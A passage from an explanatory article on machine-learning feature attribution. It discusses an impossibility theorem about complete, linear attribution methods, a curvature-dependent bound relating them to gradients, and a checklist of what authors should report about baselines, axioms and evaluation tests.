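The argument needs two conditions. First, the class of possible models has to be rich enough to contain pairs like A and B, with opposite behaviour near the input and the same difference from the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues call this moderately rich and note that neural networks meet it easily. Linear models don't, because a linear model's score reveals the sign of its slope. Second, at least part of the reference has to lie outside the neighbourhood in question. Otherwise the model couldn't compensate elsewhere for its behaviour near the input.

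Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove a result that seems to conflict with this. They show that methods with completeness, linearity and zero scores for ignored features stay close to the gradient multiplied by the distance from the baseline, which would reveal the slope. The two results are compatible because how close the methods stay depends on the model's curvature. The gap is at most $\tfrac12LdM$, where $d$ is the number of features, $M$ the largest curvature anywhere in the input space and $L$ a constant for the method. The gap is small for a nearly straight model, but the bound guarantees nothing for Model B, which has a sharp corner. It also guarantees little for most networks applied to photographs, where $d$ is large.

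The theorem proves that completeness and linearity alone can't justify conclusions about local behaviour, about whether a model relies on a spurious feature, or about what a rejected applicant could change to get a different decision. Because it is a worst-case result, it doesn't prove that SHAP scores are uninformative for every trained network. Sarpong and Commey describe it more loosely as proof that disagreement between methods is unavoidable, but the theorem doesn't compare methods.

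The plain gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Its scores for A and B are 1 and −1, which is right for a small enough change, but the gradient too can be wrong for a larger one. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first deciding exactly what question to answer, then answering it by evaluating the model repeatedly on changed inputs. In the example, one evaluation at 1.1 is enough. Many features and vague questions require more evaluations, but each one shows how the model actually behaves.

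### What authors should state

If no single list of invariances suits every reader, authors must at least state their choices. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use feature attributions. They also suggest a fair rule for the dispute over baselines: dependence on the baseline is a fault only if authors leave the baseline unnamed or present their scores as the only possible ones.

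To define the question an explanation answers, authors should state the model, the exact output they explain, such as a logit or a probability, and the baseline or reference data. They should also state what counts as a feature and whether they removed signs or rescaled the map for display.

Four items describe how the method represents a missing feature, which path or sampling scheme it follows, which axioms it satisfies and violates, and how large its approximation error is, with random seeds if it uses sampling.

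The remaining three concern evidence. Authors should report at least one of Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation tests, at least one measure each of faithfulness and stability, and the known failures that could affect their setting. For a table with correlated columns, that would include stating whether the SHAP values assume independent features or use conditional averages.

These items would have exposed many of the hidden choices behind conflicting maps, but they don't cover the units or zero point of the data, which is the gap the 2017 experiment found. The 17 axioms that Sarpong and Commey list include implementation invariance but not affine scale invariance. An author could satisfy the item on baselines by writing "zero baseline". For Tan's digits, a reader would take that to mean black when it means dark grey. Stating the baseline in the original units, or printing it as a picture,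 would remove the ambiguity.
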